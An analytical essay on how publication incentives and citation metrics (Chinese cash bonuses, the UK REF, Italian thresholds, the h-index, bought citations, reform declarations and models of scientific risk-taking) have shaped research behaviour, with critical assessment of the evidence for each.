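Money for a university reaches its researchers only indirectly, but some institutions have paid authors for their papers. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) examined whether this worked at *Science*, one of the world's most selective journals. They compared countries' submissions and publications there from 2000 to 2009 under three kinds of incentive: cash bonuses for authors, as in China, South Korea and Turkey; funding for departments, as in Britain; and career rewards for individuals.

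Cash bonuses raised the number of submissions but had no effect on publication success, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011). Incentive policies overall were associated with increases in both, so departmental funding and career rewards presumably did more for publication than cash. Bonuses may persuade people to submit papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. Each submission takes the author little effort but adds work for the journal's editors and reviewers.

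*Science* rejects most submissions, however, and authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, so the result is weak evidence about whether cash raises a country's total output. Countries that adopted bonuses may also have had fast-growing research systems that would have sent more papers to *Science* anyway.

China had the most extensive publication bonuses, but Retraction Watch's *Paid to publish* (2017) found institutions in other countries that offered almost $14,000 for a paper. The Chinese practice started around 1990 in the physics department of Nanjing University, which paid $25 for each paper in an indexed journal. Nanjing then published more indexed papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its rules. This history comes from *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017), which collected 168 bonus policies that 100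 Chinese universities issued between 1999 and 2016.

The payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 for one paper. The average for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016. Quan and colleagues cite one estimate that a Chinese university professor earned about $8,600 a year at the time. Papers in less prestigious journals earned much less. The average bonus for a paper in *LIBRI*, a library science journal with a low impact factor, fell from $650 to $484. In 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could claim the bonus.

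The largest sums were rare. *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment* reports a survey of 731 researchers, 75% of whom said their department or university rewarded papers in foreign English-language journals. Typical payments were between 500 and 5,000 yuan, or about $75 to $750 at the exchange rate Quan and colleagues used.

Early university policies often paid the same amount for any indexed paper, which applied the Australian formula to individuals. Later policies paid according to the journal's impact factor or rank. At Zhejiang University, a *LIBRI* paper would have earned $525 in 2002 and nothing from 2010, while the bonus for *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000 to $45,000 between 2002 and 2015. Quan and colleagues welcome the shift to journal-based bonuses as a move from quantity to quality, although they call the impact factor a poor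 measure of a single paper. Less prestigious universities paid more than elite ones for the same journal, and some increased their bonuses for low-ranked journals while elite universities were cutting theirs.

The best-known example of a researcher profiting from these bonuses, though an extreme one, is Professor Gao, a chemist at Heilongjiang University. He published 279 papers in one journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and received more than half of all the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. His laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal. This looks like incremental work done for the bonus, but it was not necessarily salami slicing, since a new structure can be a separate result.

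Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with a radical increase in Chinese publications, but acknowledge that they didn't test whether the two were correlated. Between 1995 and 2013, China's indexed papers rose about 17-fold and its spending on research and development rose more than 30-fold, which could explain the growth without any bonuses. Sandström and Van den Besselaar, two of Butler's critics, estimate that differences in overall funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited output. Quan and colleagues also report that published corrections by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, but a country that publishes many more papers will also publish many more corrections.

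In 2020 the Chinese authorities called for an end to "SCI supremacy", the habit of judging research by papers in the Science Citation Index, and wanted evaluators to look at content and practical contributions, as *Beyond the Binary* (2025) describes. China also banned financial rewards for authorship. This change may be more informative than the introduction of the bonuses, because it happened across the country at about the same time and ran against the trend.

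Published figures show no clear effect of the ban so far. *PreprintMatch* (2022) compared preprints with their journal versions and found that researchers in China added more authors before publication than researchers in similarly productive countries. It suggests that bonuses might explain the added authors, and it found no change yet after the ban. Papers take a long time to write and publish, so 2022 was early to look for one. Bonuses are also a doubtful explanation if, as Quan and colleagues found, most universities paid only the first author.

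*The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives a longer series, in which China's publications in Scopus, another citation database, rose from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. The paper calls this an increase of 54%, but its own counts imply that output more than doubled. The number of papers with no foreign co-author grew fastest. Their field-weighted citation impact, a measure of citations in which 1 is the world average for a paper's field, rose from 0.85 to about 1.01.

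Output didn't fall when the government told Chinese universities to stop paying for papers, and citations to the papers improved. Chinese scientists could be doing better work without bonuses. But the improvement could also continue an earlier rise in impact, or reflect the growth of Chinese publishing, which gives scientists more Chinese papers to cite and more colleagues to cite theirs. Output could have held up because promotion committees can still count papers without paying for them. The study only describes the trend, and it can't separate these explanations because no group of Chinese universities was exempt from the order.

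### British deadlines

Britain has linked funding to research assessments since 1986, but expert panels judge the work instead of counting it. The 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF) usually required four outputs per researcher. A fifth paper earned nothing unless it was better than one of the other four, so researchers had little direct reason to split a study into many papers.

It did give universities a reason to choose their submissions carefully. Journal articles made up 57% of what they submitted in 2001 and 77% in 2014, according to a study that Purnell cites, while the share of books, chapters and conference papers fell. Because universities chose what to submit, the shift could reflect a change in selection as well as in what academics wrote.

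Britain's citation impact rose between 1991 and 2008 and passed that of the United States, according to a report quoted in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015), an essay critical of the assessments. The essay adds that this result rests almost entirely on the natural sciences. There is also no comparison with a Britain that had no assessments, and the figures for Australia show how much such results can depend on the years chosen.

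Deadlines are a better test, because they are known in advance and the same academics work before and after them. In the arts and humanities, about 10% of the outputs that universities submitted to the 2014 assessment came from the first of its six years and about 25% from the last, according to Times Higher Education's *In response*. An even spread would put about 17% in each year. But these figures, too, cover only submitted work, and academics may prefer to submit their most recent research.

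Groen-Xu and colleagues (2023) compared papers published shortly before and shortly after the assessment deadlines. They found more papers before a deadline, and those papers received fewer citations. This is stronger evidence than a national trend, since it is hard to think of anything else in British science that follows the assessment calendar. But part of the effect must come from academics finishing papers earlier than they otherwise would. That doesn't change the total over the whole cycle, and the harm is whatever they lose by hurrying. We also can't tell from this comparison how British research would look without assessments, because academics who publish after one deadline are already working towards the next.

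### Italian professors after 2012

Italy tied academic careers to publication and citation counts. Since 2012, anyone who wants to become a professor there has first had to obtain a national qualification, and in the sciences the original rules set thresholds for papers, citations and the h-index. Scientists who fell just short of a threshold knew which number they had to raise.

D'Angelo (2024), in *Examining "Salami slicing" publications as a side-effect of research performance evaluation*, studied more than 25,000 Italian science professors before and after the change. They published significantly more after it, and their publications became less original. He found no evidence that either trend came from more salami slicing.

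The result depends heavily on how D'Angelo measured these things. Nobody can read the papers of 25,000 people to see which belong together, so he compared their reference lists. Two papers are bibliographically coupled if they cite the same earlier work. Suppose a scientist writes two papers with 30 references each. If 24 are the same, the papers probably deal with nearly the same problem, and the second adds little originality by this measure. If only three are the same, the scientist has probably moved on to something else. Papers cut from one study need much the same background literature, so more slicing should make a scientist's reference lists overlap more.

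Honest follow-up work has the same effect. A chemist who spends five years on one family of compounds will keep citing the same papers without splitting a study. D'Angelo acknowledges that coupling detects related topics rather than split studies, and he adjusted for how specialised each author was. The adjustment helps, but overlap still can't show how many studies were split. His models also explained only 30% to 40% of the variation, leaving much of it to influences he didn't measure.

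The fall in originality could mean that professors stayed closer to topics they already knew, where they could write another paper quickly. D'Angelo goes too far in concluding that his results support those who see very positive effects in quantitative assessment, and that the side effects critics warn of don't appear in the data. Less original work is one of those side effects, and an indirect measure that found no link to slicing is weak evidence that slicing didn't grow. But the decline in originality can't simply be blamed on the thresholds, because the rules covered the whole country and a comparison over time also reflects other changes in Italian science after 2012.

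Citations are easier to produce than papers because authors can add references to their own earlier work with almost no effort. Seeber and colleagues (2019) studied whether scientists did this in response to the Italian rules. *Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?* summarises their finding that scientists cited themselves more after the regulation linked careers to citations. The increase was concentrated among those with few citations and those who still needed a promotion.

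That pattern makes the study more persuasive than a general rise in self-citation would. Longer reference lists and larger teams raise self-citation for everyone, but they don't obviously explain why it rose most among the people who stood to gain. Another possible explanation is that scientists still seeking promotion also tend to publish quickly, so they have more new papers of their own to cite each year than a colleague near retirement.

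Baccini and colleagues (2019) measured countries' "inwardness", the proportion of citations to a country's papers that come from the country itself, and compared Italy with other large research nations between 2000 and 2016. Italy's inwardness increased markedly after the new evaluation policies, which Gareev and Peker cite as an example of the risks of introducing such schemes hastily. The measure can detect colleagues citing one another as a favour, which counts of self-citation miss. It also rises when Italian scientists have good reasons to cite other Italians, for example because the country is producing more research on their subjects. The comparison with other countries makes a worldwide change in citation habits an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate favours from deserved citations. Seeber and colleagues' evidence on who cited themselves more is a better reason to think that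 the Italian thresholds changed behaviour.

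## The h-index and the campaign against citation metrics, from 2005

The h-index was seven years old when Italy made it one of the thresholds for its professors. Hirsch (2020) writes in *Superconductivity, What the H?* that he thought of the index in 2003, tried it out for a couple of years, and sent a short paper to some colleagues because he didn't know what else to do with it. He posted the paper online in August 2005 at the urging of Manuel Cardona, a physicist with a long-standing interest in bibliometrics and a very high h-index. It is now by far Hirsch's most cited paper.

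Hirsch claimed that two scientists with similar h-indices are comparable in overall impact, even if one has far more papers or citations. He also thought h avoided the faults of other single numbers. Citations per paper penalise people who publish a lot, and a count of "significant" papers, such as those with more than 50 citations, depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Since h can never fall, he suggested comparing people of different ages by dividing h by the years since their first paper. A result of 1 would mark a successful physicist and 2 an outstanding one.

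Hirsch's evidence came mostly from people who were already famous. Among recent Nobel laureates in physics whom he could identify in the database, 84% had an h of at least 30. New members of the US National Academy of Sciences in physics and astronomy averaged 44. Hirsch claimed that a high h reliably indicates accomplishment. Testing that would require knowing how many people with an h of 30 had achieved little, which these figures don't measure.

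The index spread quickly, partly because anyone with access to a citation database could find it by sorting a scientist's papers by citations. A particle physics database added it almost at once, and *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* reports that by 2007 people had applied it to journals and research groups. Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science all display it. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, attribute its survival to its simplicity, since it is a single number that works at any career stage and doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold.

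### Raising the index without better work

Suppose a researcher has ten papers with 12 citations each, so h = 10. The researcher then finishes a good study and can publish it in several ways.

| Form of publication | Citations | New h-index |
|---|---|---|
| One paper | 30 | 11 |
| Two papers | 15 each | 12 |
| Three papers | 12 each | 12 |
| Three papers | 10 each | 10 |

The single paper raises h to 11 with the first 11 of its 30 citations, and the other 19 have no effect. Two papers with 15 citations each raise h to 12 with the same total of 30. Three papers with 12 each also raise it to 12, but that takes 36 citations. If the researcher splits the study into three papers that collect only ten citations each, h doesn't rise.

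A simple model in Hirsch's paper leads to a similar result for a whole career, although he didn't use it to examine splitting. It assumes that a researcher publishes p papers a year and that each paper gains c citations a year. After n years, h = pcn / (p + c). With two papers a year and eight citations a year for each, h reaches 32 after 20 years, because the first 16 years produce 32 papers and the newest of those has had four years to collect 32 citations. If the researcher splits every study in two and the citations divide evenly, there are four papers a year with four citations a year each, and h reaches 40 for the same research and the same total number of citations. In this model, splitting raises h whenever c is more than twice p, which is true throughout the range of citation records that Hirsch considered typical. Citations vary far more among real papers, so the actual gain would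 probably differ.

The index can also rank people inconsistently. Suppose Anna has four papers with four citations each (h = 4) and Ben has three papers with six each (h = 3). Both then publish three more papers with six citations each. Anna's h is still 4, because only three of her papers have more than four citations, but Ben now has six papers with six citations each, so his h is 6. Ben now ranks above Anna, although both added the same number of papers and citations. *The inconsistency of the h-index* (2011), by the bibliometricians Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck, concludes from such inconsistencies that h is not an appropriate measure of a scientist's overall impact.

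Adding authors takes even less effort than splitting a study, and the paper's citations count in full toward every co-author's h-index. Hirsch warned in 2005 that h would treat people with many co-authors "overly kindly". *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) reports that 35.5% of survey respondents said they had added an author who contributed very little. Assistant professors had 90% higher odds of doing so than full professors, which fits Fong and Wilhite's expectation that people without tenure find it hard to refuse a senior colleague. The survey went to more than 110,000 American academics and about one in ten replied, so the true share could be quite different.

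Hirsch expected self-citation to affect h less than total citations, because extra citations to papers far above or far below the threshold don't change h. He added that anyone who wanted to raise their h would cite their papers just below the threshold. *A case study of the Hirsch index for 26 non-prominent physicists* (2007) reports that removing self-citations lowered Hirsch's own index by only 10%, but lowered those of less prominent physicists more. A single reference list can raise h when many papers sit at the threshold. The researcher with 13 papers and 12 citations each could cite all 13 in the next paper and move from h = 12 to h = 13. Italian scientists cited themselves more after the 2012 rules, which suggests that some people respond to this kind of incentive.

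Friends can also cite one another. If ten researchers each write two papers a year, and every paper cites one paper by each of the other nine, each researcher gains 18 citations a year without any self-citations. People who work on the same narrow problem also have good reasons to cite each other, so a dense cluster of mutual citations doesn't prove that anyone made a deal.

### Citations under pressure

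Journal editors also want citations, because the impact factor affects a journal's prestige and subscriptions. In coercive citation, an editor tells authors to add references to the editor's journal without identifying anything missing from their paper. If a journal's 200 recent articles collect 600 citations in a year, its impact factor is 3. If the editor gets 50 authors to each add two citations of those articles, the impact factor rises to 3.5. The researchers who wrote the cited articles also gain citations, without having asked for them.

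According to *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, 14.1% of about 12,000 researchers in one survey had experienced coercion by an editor. When Fong and Wilhite asked which journals did this, more than 1,200 respondents named at least one, and their answers included 612 journals in the Scopus database. An accusation in an anonymous survey is weak evidence against any particular journal, but so many accusations are harder to dismiss. In an earlier survey that Fong and Wilhite describe, more than half of the respondents said they would add superfluous citations to a paper before sending it to a journal known for coercion.

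Peer reviewers can ask for citations to their own work, sometimes with good reason, since they are often experts on the subject. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025) analysed 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish their reviews and every version of each article. In 441 cases, a reviewer who wasn't cited in the first version of an article included a citation to their own work in the review. When the second version cited them, 92% recommended approval, compared with 76% when it still didn't.

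The difference suggests that some reviewers trade approval for citations. But authors who added the reference may also have followed the reviewer's other advice more closely, which would have improved the article. Barnett hadn't planned this comparison in advance and, unlike in his main analysis, didn't match the articles. He also found that reviewers who recommended other people's papers were less likely to approve, so requests for references often accompany critical reviews. Most reviewers approved the article without getting their citation.

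### Citations for sale

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, showed that a scientist can buy citations. They first emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities to ask how they evaluated candidates. Most of those who answered the question considered citation counts, and over 60% of these took the numbers from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied, fewer than 2%, so the survey is a poor guide to how commonly academics evaluate candidates this way.

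The team then collected 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for sudden jumps in citations. They narrowed these to 114 authors with highly irregular records and examined five of the most extreme, comparing each with a similar author in the same field. For the year when their citations peaked, Scopus, a more selective database, listed 96% fewer citations than Google Scholar for the suspicious authors and 43% fewer for the comparison authors. One scientist received 45 citations from each of 45 papers, 2,025 in all, within a single year. If all 45 papers cited the same 45 articles, that alone would produce an h-index of 45, about the level that Hirsch associated with membership of the US National Academy of Sciences.

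For their own test, the researchers invented a scientist at an invented university and used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news under his name, which cited only one another. Three preprint sites accepted the papers, though one later deleted them. The team couldn't post them on arXiv, the main preprint site in physics and computer science, because opening an account required a credible institutional address or another scientist's endorsement. Google Scholar soon credited the invented scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the totals for 20 papers that each cite the other 19. He became the 36th most cited person in his field on the site. Google Scholar continued to count citations from the deleted papers.

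Finally, the team contacted a company that had apparently supplied one of the five suspicious authors. The company charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team paid $300 and chose ten of the invented scientist's papers to be cited. Within 40 days, five new papers had each cited all ten. Those citations would raise the h-index of an unknown author with ten uncited papers from 0 to 5. Four of the five papers appeared in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, and in that journal the team found 11 authors with suspicious bulk citations.

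All this proves that the market exists, but not how large it is. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the worst cases, and their proposed warning signs can also flag a pioneer whom everyone in a small field cites repeatedly. The person who benefits may not be responsible either. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that cite certain researchers heavily, but those who benefit most deny any involvement. In May 2025, Richardson wrote in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that the site appeared to have done nothing to stop such manipulation, 15 years after a fictitious author named Ike Antkare became one of its most highly cited scientists.

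### Does the index still identify eminent scientists?

If people can raise their h-index without doing better work, it should become a worse guide to who the best scientists are. Koltun and Hafner tested something close to this prediction. They took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and reconstructed their citation records year by year. The Scopus version of the data contains 1.3 million articles and 102 million citations, and the Google Scholar version has about twice as many of each. They then checked which of the 4,000 researchers had won distinctions such as a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or membership of a national academy, and found that about a quarter had at least one.

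For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of awards, then compared the two rankings, mainly using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if the rankings put every pair of researchers in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. In physics, using Scopus, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010. By 2019 it was 0.00, so among these physicists a higher h-index no longer went with more awards. The average over all fields and both databases fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with an average τ of 0.32 for predictions from 2004 and 0.24 for those from 2014.

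Koltun and Hafner link the decline to authorship. The highly cited physicists in their data averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because large experiments list every member on every paper. When Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, the decline was still strong, so large experiments can't be the whole explanation.

Koltun and Hafner's remedy is fractional counting, which the sociologist and historian of science Derek de Solla Price had recommended in 1981 to discourage giving every author full credit. Their index, h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating h. Ten papers with 12 citations each give a sole author an h-frac of 10, but give three co-authors only 4 each. Adding an honorary fourth author to every paper would lower everyone's h-frac to 3 but leave their h-index unchanged. The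 average τ for h-frac was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, and h-frac did better than the h-index in every variation they tried, including different weights for the awards and random subsets of them.

The study has limits that matter for hiring. Awards measure reputation, and fame or fashion can sway the committees that give them. Koltun and Hafner also studied only scientists at the top of the citation rankings in 2020, many of whom got there through huge collaborations. A department choosing between two young chemists faces a different problem. They got similar results for the less cited half of their sample, but even those scientists were among the most cited in the world.

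The fall in physics came after the h-index had spread, which is consistent with Goodhart's law, but the measure could have deteriorated without anyone gaming it. Physicists formed collaborations of thousands because they needed that many people to build and run the experiments, not to raise their h-indices. In the other fields, the study can't separate useful teamwork from names that people added for credit.

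The results also don't show how h-frac would perform as a target. Koltun and Hafner point out that it doesn't seem to penalize collaboration, since the ten highest-scoring physicists include prolific collaborators such as Cardona, whose papers average 4.3 authors. But those physicists built their careers when nobody paid or promoted them according to h-frac. If universities adopted it, a senior scientist would gain by leaving a doctoral student's name off a paper. H-frac also does nothing about bought citations or splitting a study into several papers.

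### Declarations, narrative CVs and shorter lists

By 2020 Hirsch himself had written that the index could "fail spectacularly" and had severe unintended consequences. His main example was his own unorthodox theory of superconductivity, which takes up about half of his published work but accounts for less than a tenth of his citations. The example shows his frustration, but it is weak evidence of a fault in the index because, as he admitted, the theory might be wrong. He also argued that students defer to professors with a high h-index, and that reviewers favour papers likely to raise their own.

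The organised campaign had started earlier and first targeted the journal impact factor. Journal editors and publishers drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment at a cell biology meeting in December 2012. According to The Cairo Review, the declaration warns against using journal-based metrics to judge individual articles or researchers. This warning does not rule out the h-index, which is based on citations to a researcher's own papers.

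The Leiden Manifesto, which Waltman and four other specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, has a wider scope. Under its ten principles, numbers may support expert judgement but not replace it, and evaluators should allow for differences between fields and protect research of local importance. The manifesto criticises the h-index by name, noting that it rises with age even if a researcher publishes nothing new, and that some computer scientists have an h-index of about 10 in Web of Science but 20 to 30 in Google Scholar.

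In July 2022 European universities, funders and the European Commission completed an Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment. Signatories commit to relying mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. They have a good deal of freedom to decide which uses are inappropriate. They can also join the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which helps them carry out the agreement.

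Narrative CVs are one way to put these principles into practice. In 2019 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a model that replaces the list of papers with short accounts of what a researcher has contributed to knowledge, the development of other people, the research community and society. A researcher who split one study into three papers would have to describe it as one contribution or explain why it was three. But the format favours people who write well about themselves and takes longer to read, and committee members can still look up an applicant's h-index in seconds.

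A cap on the number of papers is simpler. In 2010 the German Research Foundation limited applicants to five publications in their CVs, so three thin papers from one study would use up most of the list. Fanelli and Larivière worry that such caps push scientists towards prestigious journals. This is plausible, because a reader with little time may judge five unfamiliar papers by where they appeared.

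It is much easier to find out who has signed these documents than whether signing changed anyone's decisions. Some institutions have changed their rules. Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, and more than 170 Dutch academics objected in an open letter that the new criteria would be more arbitrary. But committee members may still look up metrics that they aren't allowed to cite in their reports. The 2025 survey of promotion policies shows that metrics remain common, but not whether signatories use them less than they used to.

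A convincing study would compare the people whom signatories hired and promoted before and after signing with those chosen by similar institutions that didn't sign. Even that would be difficult, because universities that sign are probably the ones already moving away from metrics. Such studies were still scarce in 2026. The European agreement is also too recent to judge conclusively. It gives signatories five years to complete a first cycle of review, so the earliest have until 2027. China's 2020 order was a stronger intervention than any voluntary declaration, but its effect on hiring is no clearer.

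### The case for counting

The best evidence in favour of metrics comes from their first years. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) used accidental gaps in the early Science Citation Index, which covered only some journals and left out citations made in 1962 and 1963. Other departments could look up the citations a chemist received in *Nature* in 1961 but not those in 1962, although modern databases contain both. Comparing the two kinds of citation shows the effect of making citation counts visible.

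Visible citations predicted the rank of a scientist's department in 1969 about four times as strongly as invisible ones. Scientists ten percentiles higher in visible citations were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be promoted to full professor, while invisible citations had no such effect. Highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments gained the most. Visible citations helped scientists move to higher-ranked departments far away, but not nearby, which suggests that the index gave distant committees information that nearby ones already had.

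The findings for minorities are less clear. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hager and colleagues reported that minorities did not benefit. In the 2024 version, they also found no greater benefit for the average minority scientist, but a slightly greater one among the most highly cited. The study measures who got better posts, not whether they then did better work. It also covers the 1960s, when scientists had had little time to learn to collect citations for their own sake. Citation counts might be less useful for identifying overlooked talent today.

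A committee that stops using numbers has to rely more on the judgement of peers, which also has serious faults. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues described an experiment in which reviewers assessed a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported on 43 reviewers who rated 25 grant applications. Different reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. The US National Institutes of Health had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were ranking good applications, as funders often have to do, rather than weeding out bad ones.

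Citation counts can repeat the bias, since readers also notice famous names. The counts are most defensible when averaged over many papers. In a 2019 study of Britain's 2014 research assessment, Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman argued that evaluators should compare metrics with panel judgements for whole institutions rather than single papers. They found fairly good agreement in physics, clinical medicine and public health, though not in every field. An earlier official review had compared the two paper by paper and found much less agreement.

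Averaging accounts for part of this difference. Suppose a paper's citation rank typically differs from a panel's judgement by 20 points on a scale of 100, and the errors are independent. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of papers, so it is 1 point for a department with 400 papers and 10 points for a young researcher with four. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a department that specialises in a subject with few citations will look weak however many papers it has. Hiring committees face this bias too, and they also have to choose between people with only a few papers each.

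## Tests of whether career pressure makes research more incremental, 2011 to 2026

A young chemist with only four papers takes a career risk by starting a project that may produce none. Critics of metrics infer that career pressure pushes scientists towards safe, incremental work. The decline in originality among Italian professors after 2012 is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. Theorists have described several ways rewards could have this effect. Since 2011, other researchers have looked for it by comparing different kinds of funding, different career stages, and novel and ordinary papers.

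### How rewards could discourage risky work

In the 1980s Americans argued over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that the opponents could be right even if the scores were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

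Their model assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, so someone on a fixed salary will work a certain number of hours and divide them as the employer asks. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week this way, divided between writing papers, which the university can count, and exploring new problems, which it can't measure. Suppose the value of a week's work is the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of exploring, because neither is any use without the other. An even split is worth 20 × 20 = 400. The university then adds a bonus for each paper. The researcher now works 50 hours but spends them all on writing, because exploring is just as tiring and earns no bonus, so the week is worth 50 × 0 = 0.

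Researchers in this model divide their time so that the last hour on each task brings them the same return. Since exploring earns nothing extra, they will keep exploring only if writing earns nothing extra either. The best contract is therefore a fixed salary with no bonus.

That conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If writing papers made exploring easier, a bonus for papers could encourage both. Many scientists would also keep exploring out of curiosity, so the real loss should be smaller than in the example. As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving the measurable tasks to some people and the unmeasurable ones to others. A university could pay by results for routine laboratory measurements and pay a fixed salary to the people looking for new problems.

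In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a researcher changes behaviour because doing so is rewarded. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed that research could deteriorate even if nobody responded to incentives or cheated. Labs that publish more train more students who go on to run labs, and other scientists copy successful labs, so the methods that produce the most papers spread.

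Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs testing new hypotheses, of which one in ten was true. Each lab had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. Labs that put more effort into rigour had fewer false positives but took longer over each study. Journals published every positive result and no negative ones. The table uses two of Smaldino and McElreath's settings to work out what a careful lab and a hasty lab would publish, on average, in 1,000 rounds.

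| | Careful lab | Hasty lab |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 765 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| True findings published | 50 | 61 |
| False findings published | 28 | 138 |
| All papers | 78 | 199 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty lab publishes two and a half times as many papers, including more true findings, but readers can't tell which findings are true.

All the labs started out careful. After each round, one lab closed, usually an old one. The simulation then drew ten labs at random, and the one of these with the most accumulated credit founded a new lab that inherited its methods, with occasional small random changes. Over a million rounds, effort collapsed and false findings came to dominate the literature.

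Smaldino and McElreath then allowed labs to repeat one another's studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from that finding. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs could do better on average than hasty ones. But a few hasty labs escaped detection by luck and had the most credit, so their methods kept spreading.

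The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not how far it applies. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that publication volume rarely decides a career on its own, and that there is still plenty of good science. Their real-world evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, the power to detect small effects averaged 24% and did not improve, despite repeated warnings from statisticians. But it did not decline either, whereas rigour declines in the simulation.

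Unreliable work is also not the same as incremental work. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) applied the same kind of model to labs that pursue either risky or safe projects. One type of lab always took over eventually, and risk-taking labs took over more often when risky successes earned more credit. So competition between labs doesn't necessarily favour caution, though it should where committees count a breakthrough and a minor addition as one paper each. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites both Smaldino and McElreath's model and Holmstrom and Milgrom's in a study of AI research, where automation lets people adapt to rewards faster.

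Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why scientists might not want to give breakthroughs enough credit to make risk-taking worthwhile, even though they could in principle agree to do so. They start from the premise that outsiders cannot tell from a failed project whether the scientist was bold or lazy.

In their main numerical example, a scientist chooses how risky a project to attempt and how hard to work on it. At full effort, a project with a 20% risk of failure succeeds 80% of the time, and a success is worth 0.2 on average, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a project with a 50% risk and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for one with an 80% risk. Science gains most if everyone works hard on projects that fail half the time. But a scientist who puts only five-eighths of full effort into the 20% project also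 fails half the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, and colleagues see only that no paper appeared in either case.

If colleagues could observe effort, they could pay everyone who works hard the same, whatever the result, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. Since they can't, they have to reward publication, or some scientists would stop working hard. That penalises anyone whose risky project fails. Very large rewards for major discoveries would make up for the penalty, but they would leave unlucky scientists with little to live on. Scientists setting their own rewards would therefore choose a more equal system and accept more cautious research. In the example, average output is then about 0.203, 19% below the maximum.

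Everyone in this model can see exactly how valuable each discovery is, so the scientists' caution doesn't come from a bad measure. They would still be cautious if a university replaced the h-index with flawless expert judgement of results. Goodhart's law is therefore not needed to explain why scientists avoid risky research, and evidence that they avoid it is not by itself evidence against metrics.

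Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project, whereas in practice a scientist can run a safe project alongside a risky one. They proved their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of the published work. A second numerical example without that restriction led to the same conclusion.

### What novel work earns

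All this matters only if risky work is a poor bet for a career. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to estimate the odds in biomedical chemistry from almost 6.5 million abstracts. They counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article. Some papers only repeated known links, some linked known chemicals for the first time, and some introduced a chemical new to the literature. About 86% of all links that appeared between 1983 and 2008 were repeats.

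Papers with only known links received an average of 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. If 90% of projects on known links led to a paper, those projects would average about 7.5 citations each, counting failures as zero. To match that, projects on a new link would have to succeed 69% of the time, and projects on a new chemical 58%. Foster and colleagues thought that novel projects probably succeed less often than this, so a scientist who only wanted citations would stick to known links.

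They couldn't check how often risky projects fail, because a project that never leads to a paper doesn't appear in the database. Their claim that risky research doesn't bring enough citations to justify the risk therefore depends on their judgement about failure rates. They also found more novel work in papers by the winners of 137 scientific prizes. They take this as a sign that some scientists gamble on an extraordinary success, though it could also mean only that prize committees like novelty.

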